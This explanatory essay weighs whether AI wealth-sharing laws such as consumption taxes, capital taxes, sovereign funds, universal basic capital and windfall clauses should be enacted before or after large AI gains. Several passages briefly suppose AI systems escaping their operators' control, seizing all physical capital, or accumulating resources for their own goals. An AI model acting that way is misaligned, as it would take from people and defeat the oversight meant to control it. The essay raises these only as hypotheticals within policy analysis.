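# Whether laws to share AI-generated wealth must come before the wealth

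## What sharing laws are and why their timing matters

Sharing laws are taxes, public ownership rules and binding profit-sharing rules meant to spread the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) beyond the people who own it. Interest in them comes from the forecast that if AI comes to do most valuable work, income that now reaches households as wages may go to the owners of AI firms, chips and robots. Nobody yet knows whether the forecast is right, so legislators have to decide when to pass a law as well as what it should contain. A sharing law is early if it is passed before the large gains appear and late if it is passed afterwards.

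The strong form of the forecast concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that, together with robotics, can do essentially all economically valuable work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) use this definition in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a primer for the Brookings Institution. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a stricter one in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, under which machines must do every such task better than people and without help. They add that no such transformation has happened yet.

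### How income moves from workers to owners

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of firms, machines, buildings and other assets. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measures the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts the latest US labour share at 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes decades of decline to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad, and lists AI only as a possible recent factor.

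A small invented economy shows why capable machines could push the share much lower. It has 100 workers, each earning $60,000 a year, and a handful of owners. Output is worth $10 million a year, of which workers receive $6 million and owners $4 million, so the labour share is 60 percent. Then a robot that can do everything a worker does becomes available to rent for $20,000 a year. Employers have no reason to pay a person more than that, so wages fall to $20,000. Even if every worker keeps a job, wages now total $2 million and the labour share is 20 percent. Firms then rent 100 robots, add buildings and equipment to match, and double output to $20 million. Workers still receive $2 million while owners receive $18 million, so the labour share falls to 10 percent.

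Ordinary machines have not done this because they needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to swing them, while hands gain value as hammers pile up. Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily firms swap capital for labour when their relative price changes. If it is below one, extra capital lowers returns so fast that the capital share shrinks, and if it is above one, the capital share grows. According to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, most past estimates are well below one. The whole result in the robot example depends on the assumption that the robot is a perfect substitute for a worker.

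In a model by Growiec and colleagues, labour's long-run share of income depends on whether AI can do every essential task. Output needs physical capital and thinking work, and either people or AI can do the thinking. If some essential tasks still require a person, workers crowd into those tasks, their work becomes the scarce input, and labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run. If AI can do all the essential tasks, labour's share tends to zero and the share of physical capital, which includes chips and robots, tends to one. AI's share of income can rise at first in both cases, so legislators could not tell from early data which outcome to expect.

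It also matters who owns the capital. Each person has only one brain to hire out but can accumulate and inherit capital without limit. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

The labour share can fall without wages falling, though both fall in the invented economy. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) starts from 2 percent annual growth and a labour share of 60 percent. If AI raises growth to 5 percent for ten years, the labour share can fall to about 45 percent and workers as a group will still earn what they would have earned without AI. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent. If it falls further at that growth rate, to 22.9 percent,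 a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP makes up the difference. These are totals for all workers, so they can mask heavy losses in particular occupations. The target is also modest, because it only maintains the earnings workers would have had without AI and leaves the rest of the gains with owners. The author concedes that redistribution would be very difficult if the labour share collapsed and growth stayed ordinary.

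### Three families of sharing law

Taxes take a fraction of wages, spending, profits or wealth, and the government can spend the proceeds on services or on a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone. Public stakes give income-producing assets to the state, through a sovereign wealth fund, or to its citizens, through universal basic capital, which puts shares or similar assets in each citizen's own name. Profit-sharing commitments bind firms by contract to give up part of their profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known of these, in which an AI firm promises in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits.

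Firms sign a Windfall Clause voluntarily, but it counts as a sharing law only if signing creates an enforceable duty rather than just a public promise.

### Why sharing laws differ from preventive rules

Many AI safety rules aim to prevent events such as the theft of a dangerous model or an AI system escaping its operators' control. Such a rule must be in force before the event. A rule adopted afterwards may help prevent a repeat, if one is possible, but it cannot undo the harm.

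A sharing law becomes more valuable after the wealth arrives. A 10 percent levy on AI profits raises $1 billion when profits are $10 billion and $100 billion when they are $1 trillion. The need for the money can also grow. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others', and calculates the tax on the gainers that would keep the losers as well off as before. The required rate starts at zero and rises as the losers' wages fall.

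A sharing law passed late can still help, just as relief money can help after a flood, whereas a levee has to be built beforehand. But a large need for relief does not guarantee the votes for it. As the need grows, a sharing law may become more valuable but harder to pass, and most of the dispute over timing is about whether that will happen.

Sharing laws are also useful only if preventive laws work or turn out not to be needed. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems disregard human property rights and seize all physical capital. Redistribution policies would then be irrelevant, and the rest of their analysis assumes that humanity avoids this outcome.

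### Four dates that arguments about timing confuse

A sharing law is enacted when a legislature passes it or a firm signs a contract. Ownership or liability becomes fixed on another date, when the public acquires its shares or a firm comes to owe money. The first payment is made on a third date. The date when large gains appear is separate from all three, and no legislature controls it.

Suppose large gains appear in 2035. The table shows what the other dates might be for four kinds of law, including a capital levy, a one-time tax on existing wealth. The years are illustrative.

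| Sharing law | Enactment | Ownership or liability fixed | First payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund that buys AI shares | 2027 | 2028, when the fund buys | 2030, as small dividends |
| Annual tax on AI profits | 2027 | Each year, as firms earn the profit | 2028 |
| Windfall contract | 2027 | 2027 for the duty to pay; the amount depends on later profits | 2036 |
| Capital levy | 2037 | A set valuation day in 2037 | 2038 |

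The date of purchase matters a great deal for public stakes. A fund that buys shares in 2028 pays a price that already includes the growth investors then expect, and it profits from any growth beyond that. A fund that buys in 2036 pays a price that already includes the gains made by then. Passing an annual profits tax in 2027, by contrast, does not secure revenue for 2035, because firms become liable only as they earn each year's profit and any legislature in between can repeal the tax. Governments can also sell their shares, but a sale, unlike a repeal, brings in money. Two laws enacted on the same date can therefore differ considerably in how well they secure the public's share of later gains.

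The way Korinek and Lockwood sort policies by stage fits this distinction. They place sovereign wealth funds, windfall clauses and universal basic capital in a preparatory stage, before labour loses its importance, and leave most new taxes on AI for later. But they would strengthen the administration of consumption taxes now, so that it is ready before a government needs to rely on it.

Large gains also don't arrive on a single date. Share prices can climb for years before profits do, so investors may already hold much of the new wealth while tax authorities still see little income. The useful dividing line between early and late laws is the point at which income from AI becomes large.

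A contingent rule is designed to be adopted before any payment is due. A legislature enacts the rule or a firm signs it, and payment is owed only if gains pass a stated threshold.

### Comparing an early rule with a late one

A law's expected yield is *p* × *s* × *G*, where *p* is the probability that the law is in force and enforced, *s* is the share of the gains it takes, and *G* is the total gains. The probability has to account for failure to pass, repeal, defeat in court and successful evasion, any of which could stop the money from arriving.

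An early rule carries a further cost, *C*, because lawmakers may act on a forecast that turns out wrong. They may drive investment abroad or tie up public money in shares that then fall. Writing 1 for the early rule and 2 for the late one, the early rule is better when

*p*₁ × *s*₁ × *G* − *C* > *p*₂ × *s*₂ × *G*

The numbers in this example are illustrative. AI is equally likely to bring gains of $2,000 billion a year or no large gains, so expected gains are $1,000 billion a year. A legislature can pass a rule today that takes 10 percent of the gains. The rule has a 60 percent chance of surviving and working when the gains arrive, so its expected yield is $60 billion a year. If the gains never come, the rule does $20 billion of damage a year. The chance of that is even, so the expected damage is $10 billion a year, which leaves the early rule with an expected net value of $50 billion a year.

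Lawmakers who wait will know how large the gains are, and suppose that this lets them take 20 percent without scaring off investment. If the chance of passing and enforcing such a law later is 50 percent, waiting yields $100 billion, twice the value of the early rule. If the chance is 10 percent, waiting yields $20 billion and the early rule wins easily. The answer flips where the two are equal, at a later chance of 25 percent:

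*p*₂ = (*p*₁ × *s*₁ × *G* − *C*) ÷ (*s*₂ × *G*) = 50 ÷ 200

The flipping point also depends on other terms. If the early rule has only a 30 percent chance of surviving, its value drops to $20 billion, and waiting is better at any later chance above 10 percent. *G* may also be smaller for the late rule, which usually misses whatever owners earned before it passed. Likewise, an early rule that discourages investment could shrink the gains it was meant to share.

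Multiplying the average chance of a late law by the average gains works only if the two are unrelated, and with AI they may be related. Suppose gains will be either $500 billion or $1,500 billion, with even chances, so the average is still $1,000 billion, and the chance of a late law averages 25 percent. If large gains weaken the public's political influence, the chance might be 45 percent when gains are small and 5 percent when they are large. The late rule then yields $30 billion on average. If large gains instead lead voters to demand a share, the chance might be 5 percent when gains are small and 45 percent when they are large, and the late rule yields $70 billion. The early rule is worth $50 billion in both cases, so it is better than the late rule in the first and worse in the second, even though the average chance of a late law is the same.

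No one has observed politics in a fully automated economy, so evidence on this point has to come from similar cases. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI, point out that essentially every developed country already sustains large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly. These transfers are a reason to put the chance of passing sharing laws after the wealth arrives above zero. They are weaker evidence about a world in which nearly everyone's labour has little market value and few taxpayers with wages remain.

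Three positions on timing reflect different guesses about these terms. Some writers want the rules in place before the gains because they expect little chance of passing them later. Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, holds that the more workers AI replaces, the harder it becomes to build the institutions they will need. Huang and Manning, in *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth*, warn that the power to redistribute may be gone by the time the need is clear. Others would wait until the gains are visible, because they believe that governments will still be able to act and that laws built on forecasts do harm. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), two Tax Foundation staff, take this view in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, writing in the headline that the tax code "doesn’t need an apocalypse clause". Supporters of contingent rules, including O’Keefe and colleagues, want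 firms or governments to commit early, with payment due only past a threshold, so that a wrong forecast does little harm.

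## How the money would be raised and who would control it

Governments in rich countries rely heavily on taxing work, so a fall in labour's share of national income could shrink their revenue just as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the post-labour stage, wages dwindle as a share of national income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting taxes from wages to consumption. In the AI-centred stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and also absorb a growing part of it for purposes other than human consumption. If that stage arrives, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI capital.

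### The limit on wage taxes

A higher tax on wages takes more of each dollar people earn, but they may respond by working less. The elasticity of labour supply measures this response. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5 percent. Past some tax rate, further increases reduce revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most a government can collect. Write *a* for the capital share, *e* for the elasticity and *t* for the tax rate. Work is proportional to (1 − *t*) to the power *e*. Total wages fall by less than work does, because each remaining hour has more capital behind it and earns more, so they are proportional to (1 − *t*) to the power *e*(1 − *a*). Revenue is *t* times total wages, and it peaks at a tax rate of 1 ÷ (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)). Labour's share of output is 1 − *a*, so the maximum revenue as a share of output is

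(1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

With an elasticity of 0.5 and a capital share of 0.35, the most a wage tax could raise is 0.65 ÷ 1.325, or about 49 percent of output. With a capital share of 0.9, as in the invented economy after the robots double its output, the maximum is 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 9.5 percent. The tax rate that raises the most revenue rises from about 75 percent to about 95 percent, so the government would take nearly everything workers earn and still collect less than a tenth of output. All US taxes together now raise about 25 percent of GDP. At this elasticity, a wage tax alone could not raise that much once the capital share passed about 71 percent.

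These figures are shares of output, which may grow. In this example, output would have to grow about fivefold for the maximum revenue to stay the same in dollars. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labour earnings could rise in absolute terms, but they expect labour's falling share of output to push governments towards other sources of revenue, because the usual measures of social welfare give weight to relative inequality.

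### Why consumption taxes come first

A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a tax on the wealth people already hold. Under a 25 percent consumption tax, $125 buys goods worth $100, just as it would if the government took 20 percent of the money before it was spent. The tax therefore collects from owners of wealth when they spend, even if nobody earns a wage.

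A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving intact. Suppose a saver has $100,000 and can earn 5 percent by waiting a year before she spends it. Under the 25 percent consumption tax, she can buy goods worth $80,000 now or $84,000 next year, so waiting still gains her 5 percent. If the government instead takes 40 percent of investment income, she can buy goods worth $100,000 now or $103,000 next year, and waiting gains her only 3 percent. People who save less build less capital, and the economy grows more slowly.

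In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that taxes ordinary investment income can always make some people better off and nobody worse off while raising the same revenue. It can do this by dropping that tax, raising the consumption tax, and adjusting the wage tax so that the incentive to work stays the same. The switch needs care in practice, because a surprise increase in a consumption tax works partly as a one-time levy on savings.

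A flat consumption tax tends to take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, because poor households spend most of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood pair it with an equal payment to everyone. If the tax is 25 percent and the payment is $10,000, someone who buys $20,000 of goods pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $5,000 ahead. Someone who buys $1 million of goods pays $250,000 and gets the same $10,000 back.

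In a model with no labour, raising the consumption tax ever higher brings everyone's consumption closer to equality without discouraging saving. Real governments would face evasion long before rates got that high, and people would avoid the tax by doing more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Just replacing all current US taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes on ordinary investment income could supplement the consumption tax where these problems limit it.

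### Taxing profits above the normal return

The normal return is the profit an investor needs to invest, and rent is any profit above it. A government can in principle tax rent at close to 100 percent without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood expect this to matter more as capital's share of income grows. They list possible sources of rent, including land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, datasets that nobody can replicate and the monopoly profits of AI firms.

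Rent is hard to tell apart from a reward for risk. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth grows to be worth $110 million. The $100 million gain on the tenth looks like rent, but across all ten the investor has only turned $100 million into $110 million. A 50 percent tax on that gain would leave her with $60 million. If the government also refunded half of her $90 million in losses, she would have $105 million and pay a net tax of $5 million, which is half her actual profit.

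A tax on rents must treat gains and losses equally, and Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that governments find this hard. The problem is worse if the law comes late, because many of the failed firms have disappeared by the time the large AI fortunes are visible. A tax on the survivors can then easily take back part of the reward that persuaded investors to take the risk.

AI profits may also be too small at first to pay for much. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* covers an earlier phase in which human work still matters. If one firm has a monopoly on AI, its profit initially grows more slowly than the losses of the workers whom AI undercuts, so taxing that profit is not enough to compensate them. The government also has to tax engineers and others whose pay rises with AI. Later, the profit grows large enough to cover all the compensation.

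If AI firms compete instead, the compensation comes entirely from taxing those better-paid workers. The tax rate needed to keep the workers who lose out as well off as before eventually falls again, because the same sum becomes a smaller share of the better-paid workers' growing pay. But giving every worker the same percentage gain requires a rate that keeps rising.

### Taxing AI systems that keep what they produce

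A consumption tax raises little from wealth that no person spends. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that most wealth could become like this, either because a few owners consume all they want and reinvest nearly everything else, or because AI systems come to accumulate resources for their own goals.

In the extreme case they model, an AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it uses some resources for its own purposes, and the government taxes the remainder. People live on the tax revenue, and the AI entity reinvests what it has left. The government can therefore tax more now or leave more capital to grow and be taxed later.

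The best tax rate depends on how strongly people prefer the present to the future. If they value a benefit next year at 96 percent of the same benefit today, the best rate is 4 percent. Suppose AI capital grows from $1,000 billion to $1,200 billion in a year, after the AI entity's own spending, and keeps growing at that rate before tax. A 4 percent tax gives people $48 billion and leaves $1,152 billion to grow, so the next payment is about $55 billion. A 50 percent tax gives them $600 billion, but the next payment is only $360 billion, and later ones keep shrinking.

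The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, so it takes more than the rate suggests, 24 percent of the year's gain in this example. The best rate also depends on the preferences assumed in the model. If people care more about steady consumption over time, they want more of the benefits of fast growth early on, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate a best rate of about 11 percent for growth like that in the example. All of these figures hold only if a government can still collect taxes from the systems that run the economy.

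Governments could start with existing corporate income taxes, which they already know how to collect. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which largely exempts the normal return on capital. A tax on AI capital would have to remove that exemption.

In their December 2025 draft, Korinek and Lockwood called early adaptation "preferable" to reacting in a crisis. In a later version, they more cautiously present it as an alternative, but still suggest that gradual change may leave people better off than radical reform after the disruption.

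### Compute, robot and token taxes

Proposals for taxing AI grew partly out of an older debate about robots. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces that debate to two questions: whether tax systems favour machines over workers, and how governments should respond as machines displace workers and reduce labour tax revenue. Recent proposals focus on the inputs and outputs of AI systems. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban have suggested taxes on compute and tokens. Compute is the hardware that trains and runs AI models, and tokens are the small units of text or other data that the models process and generate.

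Korinek and Lockwood sort these taxes by what they would discourage. Taxes on owning chips or robots are taxes on capital. They make it more expensive to build the equipment that raises output, so they belong mainly in the AI-centred stage. A tax on tokens that households buy is a consumption tax and suits the post-labour stage, as does a tax on robot services such as home cleaning.

A token tax works less well if businesses have to pay it too. Suppose AI can do a design firm's drafting for $100 and a person can do it for $105. A 10 percent tax raises the price of the AI to $110, so the firm hires the person. The drafting costs $5 more than it would have without the tax, and the government collects nothing. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use and collect the tax when a household buys the final product, as value-added taxes do.

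Some economists want to influence the firm's choice, though. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that taxing machines that replace workers can steer inventors towards machines that make workers more productive. That works only while labour has substantial value, so a robot tax with this aim would have to come early, whereas one that raises money from AI systems would come late.

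### Why hardware owners might receive most of the income

Growiec and colleagues rank the options differently, with token taxes last. They draw on their model of physical capital and thinking work. They assume that AI improves faster than human thinking and that, without new policies, ownership of each input stays as unequal as it is now. They deliberately leave out the details of how people save and how firms compete, so the model indicates whether a policy raises or lowers inequality, but not by how much.

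The ranking follows from which input is scarce. Software can spread almost instantly to whatever hardware is available, but somebody has to build the hardware. Here is a simple version of their production formula, with *K* for hardware and *S* for thinking:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*S*)

With 100 units each of thinking and hardware, output is 100 and each input earns 50. If AI raises thinking to 900 units while hardware stays at 100, output rises only to 180 because hardware limits it. Hardware now earns 162, and all the thinking together earns 18, down from 50. A 10 percent tax on hardware income raises 16.2, while the same tax on income from thinking raises 1.8. A token tax can raise useful money early on, when AI software may earn a large share of income, but its yield as a share of output falls as software's share of income shrinks.

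The result depends on software staying ahead of hardware. If firms also built 900 units of hardware, output would be 900 and each input would again earn half. Growiec and colleagues assume in their baseline that capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because equal growth would hold the two shares steady in a formula of this kind. Their conclusion requires hardware to keep growing more slowly than software. This is plausible while chips and robots take years to produce in quantity, but less so if robots become good at building more robots.

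If hardware does receive most of the income, Growiec and colleagues see two effective ways to spread it. A government can tax capital and pay out a basic income, or it can give citizens capital through universal basic capital. The immediate effect on people's incomes can be the same, but the researchers expect basic capital to remain effective for longer. A basic income has to rise with capital income or it gradually becomes irrelevant, and owners of capital have a reason to lobby against those increases, hide their wealth or move it abroad. Dividends from basic capital grow with the capital automatically. However, the scheme has to stop people from selling or accumulating holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again.

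*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen and colleagues, proposes that the state auction permits to build robots and compute and pay the revenue to citizens. This resembles a capital tax, but companies would pay before they build, which makes evasion harder. Taxes on land and energy are also hard to evade, because owners cannot move land abroad and meters already record electricity use. But natural resources earn less than 5 percent of national income, so these taxes may not raise much for a long time.

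The table compares the two rankings.

| Policy | What it applies to | Korinek and Lockwood | Growiec and colleagues, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Household spending | Main tax in the post-labour stage | Reduces income inequality, but less than a capital tax |
| Compute or robot tax | Ownership of chips or robots | Mainly for the AI-centred stage | Reduces income inequality if it pays for a basic income |
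| Token tax | AI output | Post-labour stage, for households only | No lasting effect |
| Universal basic capital | Ownership of shares | A preparatory step | Reduces inequality of both income and ownership |

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers ask different questions. Korinek and Lockwood look for the taxes that do the least damage to work and investment, and savers in their model respond to tax rates. Growiec and colleagues look for the policies that most reduce inequality, and their comparison leaves out the drop in saving that is the main drawback of a capital tax. They do cite research that finds consumption taxes less harmful to investment.

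The two teams also differ over how much of the owners' income a consumption tax can reach. Suppose an owner receives $1 billion a year and spends $10 million of it. A 25 percent consumption tax collects $2.5 million, while a 20 percent tax on capital income collects $200 million. In the post-labour stage, Korinek and Lockwood can treat the difference as delayed revenue, because the owner or her heirs will pay the tax when they spend the rest. If they never spend it, the economy already resembles the AI-centred stage, where Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing capital too. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends largely on how soon owners' incomes exceed what they would ever want to spend.

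### A tax that companies pay in shares

A government can also collect company shares directly. Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund. Every year, companies above a certain value would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. The fund would then distribute the shares and cash to all adult citizens.

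A company would pay by issuing new shares to the fund. If it has 975,000 shares, it issues another 25,000, and the fund then owns 2.5 percent of the company. No cash leaves the business, but existing shareholders bear the cost because their shares now represent a smaller part of the company. Altman prefers this to a tax on profits, which companies can disguise, defer or move offshore. He also thinks citizens who own shares will want companies to grow.

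Each year's payment leaves the other shareholders with 97.5 percent of what they had. If the public keeps every share, its stake after *n* years is

1 − 0.975ⁿ

That gives it a stake of 22 percent after 10 years and about half after 27. The stake could be smaller under Altman's plan, because people could sell the shares they receive. They would only be barred from selling or borrowing against future distributions.

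The slow build-up makes the starting date important. If large gains appear in 2035, a fund that has collected the full 2.5 percent for seven years will already own about 16 percent of each company, while a fund that starts that year will have missed the rise in value. But Altman would phase the tax in, with the full rate applying only once GDP had grown by 50 percent. That would take about 20 years at 2 percent annual growth and a little over four at 10 percent. The delay protects companies if AI disappoints, but it also gives the public fewer shares before the gains, when shares are likely to be cheapest.

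Altman estimated that after a decade the fund could pay each adult about $13,500 a year. He started with US companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion, assumed both would double, and subtracted 15 percent because the tax would make these assets less attractive. A 2.5 percent tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, which is about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

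The 15 percent figure looks low. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, an annual wealth tax lowers the value of what investors already own and raises the return they need to justify holding it, and the two effects reinforce each other. A standard formula for the price of a share divides its yearly dividend by the gap between the return investors require and the dividend's growth rate. For a dividend of $4, a required return of 8 percent and growth of 4 percent, the price is $100. A tax that takes 2.5 percent of the holding every year adds 2.5 points to the gap and cuts the price by 38 percent, to about $62. The fall would be smaller if the government cut other taxes, as Altman hopes it could.

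A share tax applies to the normal return as well as to rent. If investors need a 5 percent return and the levy takes 2.5 percent of a project's value each year, a project that earns 5 percent no longer attracts their money. Altman recognised that the tax had to be much smaller than companies' average growth rate, and he worried that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. He suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, so that voters could not keep raising it. A public fund that buys shares on the market does not discourage investment in this way, because sellers receive the full price, but the government has to find the money to buy them.

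US law may already allow the government to collect taxes in company shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. They argue that the same reasoning would apply to shares. However, the ruling does not settle how courts would treat a large transfer of company stock.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz want public shares to carry votes and board seats, so that the public can block harmful decisions as well as collect income. They distrust voluntary deals between AI companies and the government, which they expect to produce non-voting shares or revenue-sharing contracts. A later administration could cancel such a contract without consulting the public.

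### How much control citizens would have

Policies that give citizens the same income can give them very different amounts of power over companies. Trammell and Ho set aside how to raise the money and order the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens.

Of the main proposals, a universal basic income gives citizens the least control. They can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies, but private owners keep the shares. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also owns shares, so it can vote on company decisions and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares themselves, so they can vote and collect dividends without a government agency.

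Trammell and Ho caution that control depends on more than one factor. A democratic government that actively votes a large fund's shares might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders who rarely coordinate. Basic capital in the form of non-voting shares would give people income but little say in how companies are run. The wording of a law can therefore matter as much as the type of policy.

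Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme version of basic capital in which citizens own particular machines and can switch them off. Workers can now pressure employers by striking, but they would lose that power if robots did all the work. An off switch would restore some of it. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that building such switches into critical infrastructure carries immense risks, and they use the idea mainly to show how far direct control could go.

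The case for giving people control is that a basic income depends on governments and owners continuing to support people whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho think this support could last, but they understand why people might want a stronger guarantee.

That does not necessarily mean the state should hand out shares, because people could buy their own with a basic income. Trammell and Ho give several reasons this might not be enough. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Spreading ownership could also protect everyone from a few owners having too much political influence, but individuals have little reason to consider that benefit when they buy shares. And a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply than individuals, or buy into private companies that they can't.

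## The case for setting the rules before the gains arrive

Workers can press for a share of national income today because employers need their labour and governments need their taxes. People who want wealth-sharing laws passed early expect AI to end both needs, so they conclude that the public should secure those laws while it still has bargaining power.

### The transition paradox

Sterri separates an easy question from a hard one. The easy question is what could replace wages, and Altman's plan to tax companies and land and pay everyone an income is one possible answer. The hard question is how a country would come to adopt such a plan. Sterri's argument that AI makes this harder has five premises:

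1. Workers won welfare states, limits on working hours, and free or subsidised education and health care through a long struggle. Economic growth alone did not bring them. (History)
2. Workers succeeded because they could stop production by striking, because full employment strengthened their bargaining position, and because political elites feared revolution, especially after 1917. (History)
3. AI will replace most workers, so strikes will do less damage and unemployed people will compete for the remaining jobs. (Forecast)
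4. People without wages will need new institutions to support them. (Forecast)
5. No other power, including the vote, will make up for the power that workers lose. (Forecast)

If all five hold, the public's need for new institutions grows as its means of winning them shrink.

Countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they grow richer. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Sterri argues against, thinks this is because voters in rich democracies want more of these things. If he is right, growth from AI would bring more social spending without much of a fight. The correlation between wealth and social spending doesn't show whether he is right, because many of the same countries acquired strong unions as they grew rich.

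Even if strikes won the welfare state, people might win its successor by other means, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise. Sterri doubts that votes would be enough. Unemployed people may fail to agree on what to demand, or may blame immigrants for their losses. As revenue from wage taxes falls, a government under no pressure is more likely to cut spending than to look for new taxes. People who are not needed as workers or soldiers would also struggle to resist anyone who took away their vote.

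Sterri adds that governments did little to tax capital and land even when organised labour was at its strongest. This supports his doubts about laws passed after the gains arrive, but it is also a problem for supporters of passing them earlier. If unions at the height of their power did not win heavy taxes on capital, weaker unions may not win them now.

The third premise may also take longer to come true than one would expect from the number of lost jobs. If machines do 95 percent of the work at a port but cannot run it without ten technicians, those ten can still close it. But they are more likely to use that power to raise their own pay than to win a basic income for the people the machines replaced.

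Sterri's main remedy is a change in what developers build, rather than a tax law. He wants AI that makes workers more productive and gives them more control over production, so that they keep enough power to win reforms.

### Spreading assets and skills in advance

Huang and Manning propose early economic rules. They favour predistribution, which means spreading assets and skills so that markets pay out income more evenly, rather than moving income afterwards, as redistribution does. Huang is a researcher at Anthropic, an AI company whose wealth such rules might share, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

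Huang and Manning object to relying on a basic income or the Windfall Clause because they see both as reactions to inequality that already exists. By the time the payments are needed, AI owners may be powerful enough to avoid taxes and citizens too weak to demand their share. Huang and Manning briefly cite the Medici and the American robber barons as people who reshaped rules in their own favour. They accept that a basic income would count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest in skills and technology. But they fear that politicians will not have the will to pass one until labour markets collapse, when the recipients would have little power to insist on an adequate amount.

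The objection applies less to the Windfall Clause, because firms sign it before they earn the profits. Huang and Manning's worry about power remains, because a firm that dominated the economy might refuse to pay. But citizens who owned shares would also depend on courts to enforce their rights.

Huang and Manning also argue that a basic income would leave ownership as concentrated as before, even if it arrived on time and in full. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured a "property-owning democracy" in which productive assets and education are widespread. Rawls thought this would give citizens economic independence and roughly equal political influence, and considered it more just than welfare-state capitalism, which supplements low incomes but often leaves wealth concentrated. Huang and Manning add that a government has less reason to listen to its citizens when it no longer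 depends on their taxes.

Their concrete measures fall under skills, infrastructure and ownership:

- For skills, they suggest AI literacy programmes, models that work well in more languages, and prizes for AI tools that serve the public.
- For infrastructure, international funds would pay for electricity, internet access and computing power in poorer regions. Governments might also guarantee every citizen a basic allocation of computing power.
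- For ownership, they suggest a national AI wealth fund, employee share plans and an "AI bond" that would pay citizens a fixed return plus a dividend. AI companies could also contribute shares in proportion to their use of publicly funded research.

In one of their examples, a trucking company that wants to run driverless lorries might give shares to a public fund in return for regulatory approval, and the drivers it replaces could receive some of them. The timing of the deal could matter because a government can offer this trade before the lorries are on the road, but has less to bargain with once the company has its approval and the drivers have gone.

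Huang and Manning cite two policies as evidence that predistribution works: the 19th-century land-grant colleges and the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. Both policies operated in an economy that paid educated people more. If AI could do every job, a degree would no longer bring a higher wage, and the skills measures would lose most of their economic value. Huang and Manning reply that people could still own AI assets and delegate work to AI systems. Under transformative AI, then, the case for predistribution depends mainly on the ownership measures.

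### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, offer a more general reason to expect the public to lose influence. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears. A state would earn no return on a school whose graduates will never pay tax, and a company would not need to attract staff with good salaries. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

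The name comes from the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A government funded by oil revenue needs only enough workers to extract and ship the oil. Drago and Laine note large exceptions to this pattern, quoting the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

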